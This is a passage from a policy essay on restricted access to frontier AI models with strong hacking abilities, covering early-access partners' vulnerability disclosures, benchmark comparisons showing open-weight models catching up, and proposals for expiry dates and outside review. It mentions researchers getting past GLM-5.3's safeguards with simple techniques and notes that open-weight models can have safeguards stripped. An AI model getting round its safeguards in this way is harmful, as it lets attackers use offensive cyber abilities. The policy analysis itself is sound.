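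The older cases are a good guide to what happens if nobody acts. Like GPS blurring, the restrictions on Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models stay in place until the people who run them decide to lift them.

Congress could have ended the GPS blurring by passing a law, whereas Anthropic restricts Mythos through private contracts. Excluded companies have no contract to enforce, and the partners that do have one benefit from being among the few with access. If Anthropic promised to open access to Mythos by a certain date, hardly anyone would have both the legal right and a reason to hold it to that promise. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

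Restricted AI releases also come faster than legislation. Congress took 24 years to replace the export-control statute that expired in 1994, and a legislature that reviewed restricted AI models even once a year would find several new ones each time. An agency could review them faster, but speed alone is not enough, because agencies renewed thousands of patent secrecy orders with little apparent scrutiny.

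Another difference is that the developer sells the thing it restricts. Scarcity can support a high price and attract publicity. A column in Business Standard called even the government's June shutdown "excellent marketing material for Anthropic". In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", a sceptical programmer suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because it was expensive to run and the company was short of computing capacity.

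A shortage of computers was a plausible explanation for the restrictions in May, but it fits later events less well. In June Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and the two versions presumably cost about the same to run. A shortage would not explain why only the hacking and biology abilities stayed restricted.

Scarcity also costs a seller money, because a customer whom Anthropic turns away can go to OpenAI or download a Chinese model. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen its restrictions, which the NSA never had with secrecy orders. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the alternatives are.

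### What the first partners gained

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect of early access on 13 American organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. He counted the software flaws made public in their products each month and compared the change with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Disclosures at the 13 organisations more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per organisation per month, and the organisations took no longer to fix reported flaws.

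The size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic chose the partners and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. The gain was only about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China, according to a summary of the study quoted in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. That comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have received access in June.

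Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure, down 0.9 percentage points from an earlier rate of 1.4 percent. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the study is better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that early access prevented attacks.

Excluded companies benefited indirectly, because independent researchers who earn bounties for finding software flaws seem to have moved to code that Mythos had not already searched. These researchers had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

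Even so, the partners have an advantage over excluded rivals. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control because it divides access to a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. The restriction could also give one American security firm an advantage over another if only one of them can search its products for flaws with Mythos. The study counts flaws rather than sales, so it does not show that partners have won customers this way.

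### How soon open models caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar hacking abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics considered the two models equal on a range of tests. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

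Open-weight models are a bigger threat to the defenders' head start. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer can't recall the copies. One way to compare such models with Mythos Preview is ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model scores points for each step towards a working attack, from reaching the flawed code and crashing it to running code of its own.

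| Model | Available for download | Days after Mythos Preview | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Never | 0 | 57.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16 | 70 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Due by July 27 | 111 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 25 | 140 | 54.4 |

The scores come from different testers, so small differences mean little. Government testers produced the Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 scores, while the GLM-5.3 score comes from Z.ai's own model page, *GLM-5.3*.

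Kimi K3 was clearly better than earlier open models but weaker than Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, found that it never reached the final step on any of the 41 flaws tested, while the leading American models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was more reliable than earlier open models but solved none of the company's hardest tasks.

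GLM-5.3 came much closer. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic's researchers concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Both companies have a reason to play up the model's abilities, Z.ai to make it look strong and Anthropic to make it look dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But CAISI, the American institute, also ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

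On this evidence, defenders' head start over attackers with Mythos Preview's abilities lasted about four and a half months, less than the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Other measures give longer gaps. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for earlier open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench.

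American developers had built stronger models by then. Their leading models averaged 76.2 on ExploitBench in July with safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So GLM-5.3 ended the head start that Mythos Preview had provided, but not the one from later models.

That newer lead may also be short. In November, the testing company Vals had AI models attack two simulated corporate networks, according to Mediafax, citing WIRED. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81 percent of the goals, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent. In the harder network, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. But each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model.

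The restrictions may have slowed the open models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking answers, which could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones. If so, opening Mythos would give rivals better hacking answers to train on. Restricting access gives only limited protection, though, because Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

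A head start also helps only organizations that fix their systems before it ends. The blog jyn.dev argues that the hard part is installing patches, because critical systems may need a site visit or a carefully staged update. A power company running an operating system from 2012 gains nothing from a repair to the latest version of Linux. For such a company, 140 days may have been far too short, while a large software firm could have repaired much of its code in that time.

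### Deadlines and conditions for ending a restriction

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for AI restrictions that expire unless the developer renews them and gives reasons. Rosenquist's rule is one of the closest proposals, and Z.ai has tried a simple deadline. On August 14 it announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and would let selected security partners use the model first. It published the weights three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

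Z.ai met its promised date, but its safeguards were still weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques. The company also planned to reserve its most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, so some access would stay restricted even after this short restriction ended.

Requiring published reasons would give outsiders something to check, which they lacked when Anthropic declared its safeguards ready in June. However, a developer that renews its own restriction could repeat the same reasons at each renewal. The requirement would be a much stronger limit if an outsider could reject those reasons.

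A restriction could end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Anthropic's stated purpose for Glasswing was to let defenders find and fix flaws first, which suggests ending the restriction once they have done so, although Anthropic never adopted such a rule. It is hard to decide when that work is finished, because each new model finds flaws that the last one missed and, as Mosk notes, a vendor's fix does not show whether users have installed it. A narrower condition, such as repairs to a set share of the flaws found by one model, would be measurable but would still miss a power company that had not installed the fixes.

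Tying the end of a restriction to rival models is more practical. Anthropic argued against the June export controls on the ground that other companies' models could do the same things. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* likewise bases its case for restricted access on how much time defenders have left to prepare. If either company applied this reasoning to its own restrictions, it would lift them once an equally capable model was free to download. For Mythos Preview, that would have been around the end of August, when opening access would have given attackers little they could not already get.

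The drawback is that the least careful developer would set the date for everyone else. The date would also depend on the choice of test, since estimates of the gap range from four months to eight, though the eight-month figure, CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers general abilities. The supply of open models could also end for reasons unrelated to security. Business Standard reported that Chinese officials were considering export bans on their own companies' best models.

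### Fairer access and outside review

Other reforms would change who gets access without ending the restriction. OpenAI has called for objective criteria and Anthropic has published some, but neither lets rejected applicants appeal to anyone outside the company. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August wanted a way for developers to contest government restrictions. The same argument applies to a small security firm that a developer turns away.

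Published criteria can help attackers too, by showing them which documents to forge. A developer could keep some of its fraud checks secret and still tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed. But admitting applicants fairly may make a restriction last longer, because the people most likely to campaign against it would already have access.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have an independent body make these decisions instead of developers. The body would assign each model to one of three tiers: open access for learning, registered access for research and business, and vetted access for the most capable systems. It would consider the model's abilities, its autonomy, the field it is for, and its intended use and safety record, and apply the most restrictive tier that any of these indicates. Toh and Jain want such bodies to publish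 their criteria, the evidence they require and the conditions of access.

Their plan gives the top tier no end date and leaves open whether models would ever move down. They describe that tier as covering systems "at or near the frontier", but also refer to thresholds. If the boundary moves with the best models, Mythos Preview would eventually drop out of the top tier. If the boundary is a fixed level of hacking ability, every later Mythos model would probably stay there for good.

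The hardest part of outside review is finding a reviewer that is competent and independent. CAISI has the expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls. A new body would depend on developers for access to their models and would have to finish each review within weeks. American reviewers also could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that the reviewers had placed in the top tier.

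Competition authorities already have some independence from both sides. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns in its title about the concentration of power, a broader concern than a competition case would address. American law lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions, so an excluded firm would probably need evidence that Anthropic was using security as a pretext to weaken competitors.

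An investigation could uncover such evidence where a customer could not. But competition cases often take years, and no Mythos model has stayed the newest for three months. An authority that ordered Anthropic to give a company access to a model would also have to decide the security question of whether that company could be trusted with it.

### The case against automatic expiry

Any fixed date assumes that the danger will fade by then, or that someone will notice if it hasn't. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported on December 2 that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. Earlier test networks contained a deliberate route for an attack, but AISI, the British institute, had strengthened this one and planted none. Someone setting an expiry date in April could not have relied on tests of this ability. This is a stronger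 argument against a deadline for the whole tier than against one for old models, which don't get better at hacking when a new model arrives.

A restriction can also lapse by accident, as the chemical-plant programme did when one senator objected. If a lapse opened access to a hosted model such as Mythos, the developer could restrict it again, but attackers would keep any exploits they had written in the meantime. If the lapse required a developer to publish a model's weights, nobody could undo the release.

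Deadlines might also lead developers to release less. If giving a model to partners set a deadline for public access, a cautious developer could avoid the deadline by keeping the model inside the company. Hospitals and banks that would have been partners would then have no access to it. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating internal-only models in November, for other reasons. Developers have a commercial reason not to do this, because they can't sell subscriptions to a model that nobody outside can use, but they could still earn money by using the model for their own research.

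These objections are strongest if the model opens to everyone on the expiry date. Under a milder rule, a developer that failed to justify its restriction would lose sole control over admissions. Applicants who met the published criteria would then get access, and an outside reviewer would hear appeals. A missed deadline would not release an unguarded model to the public, but the restricted tier would continue.
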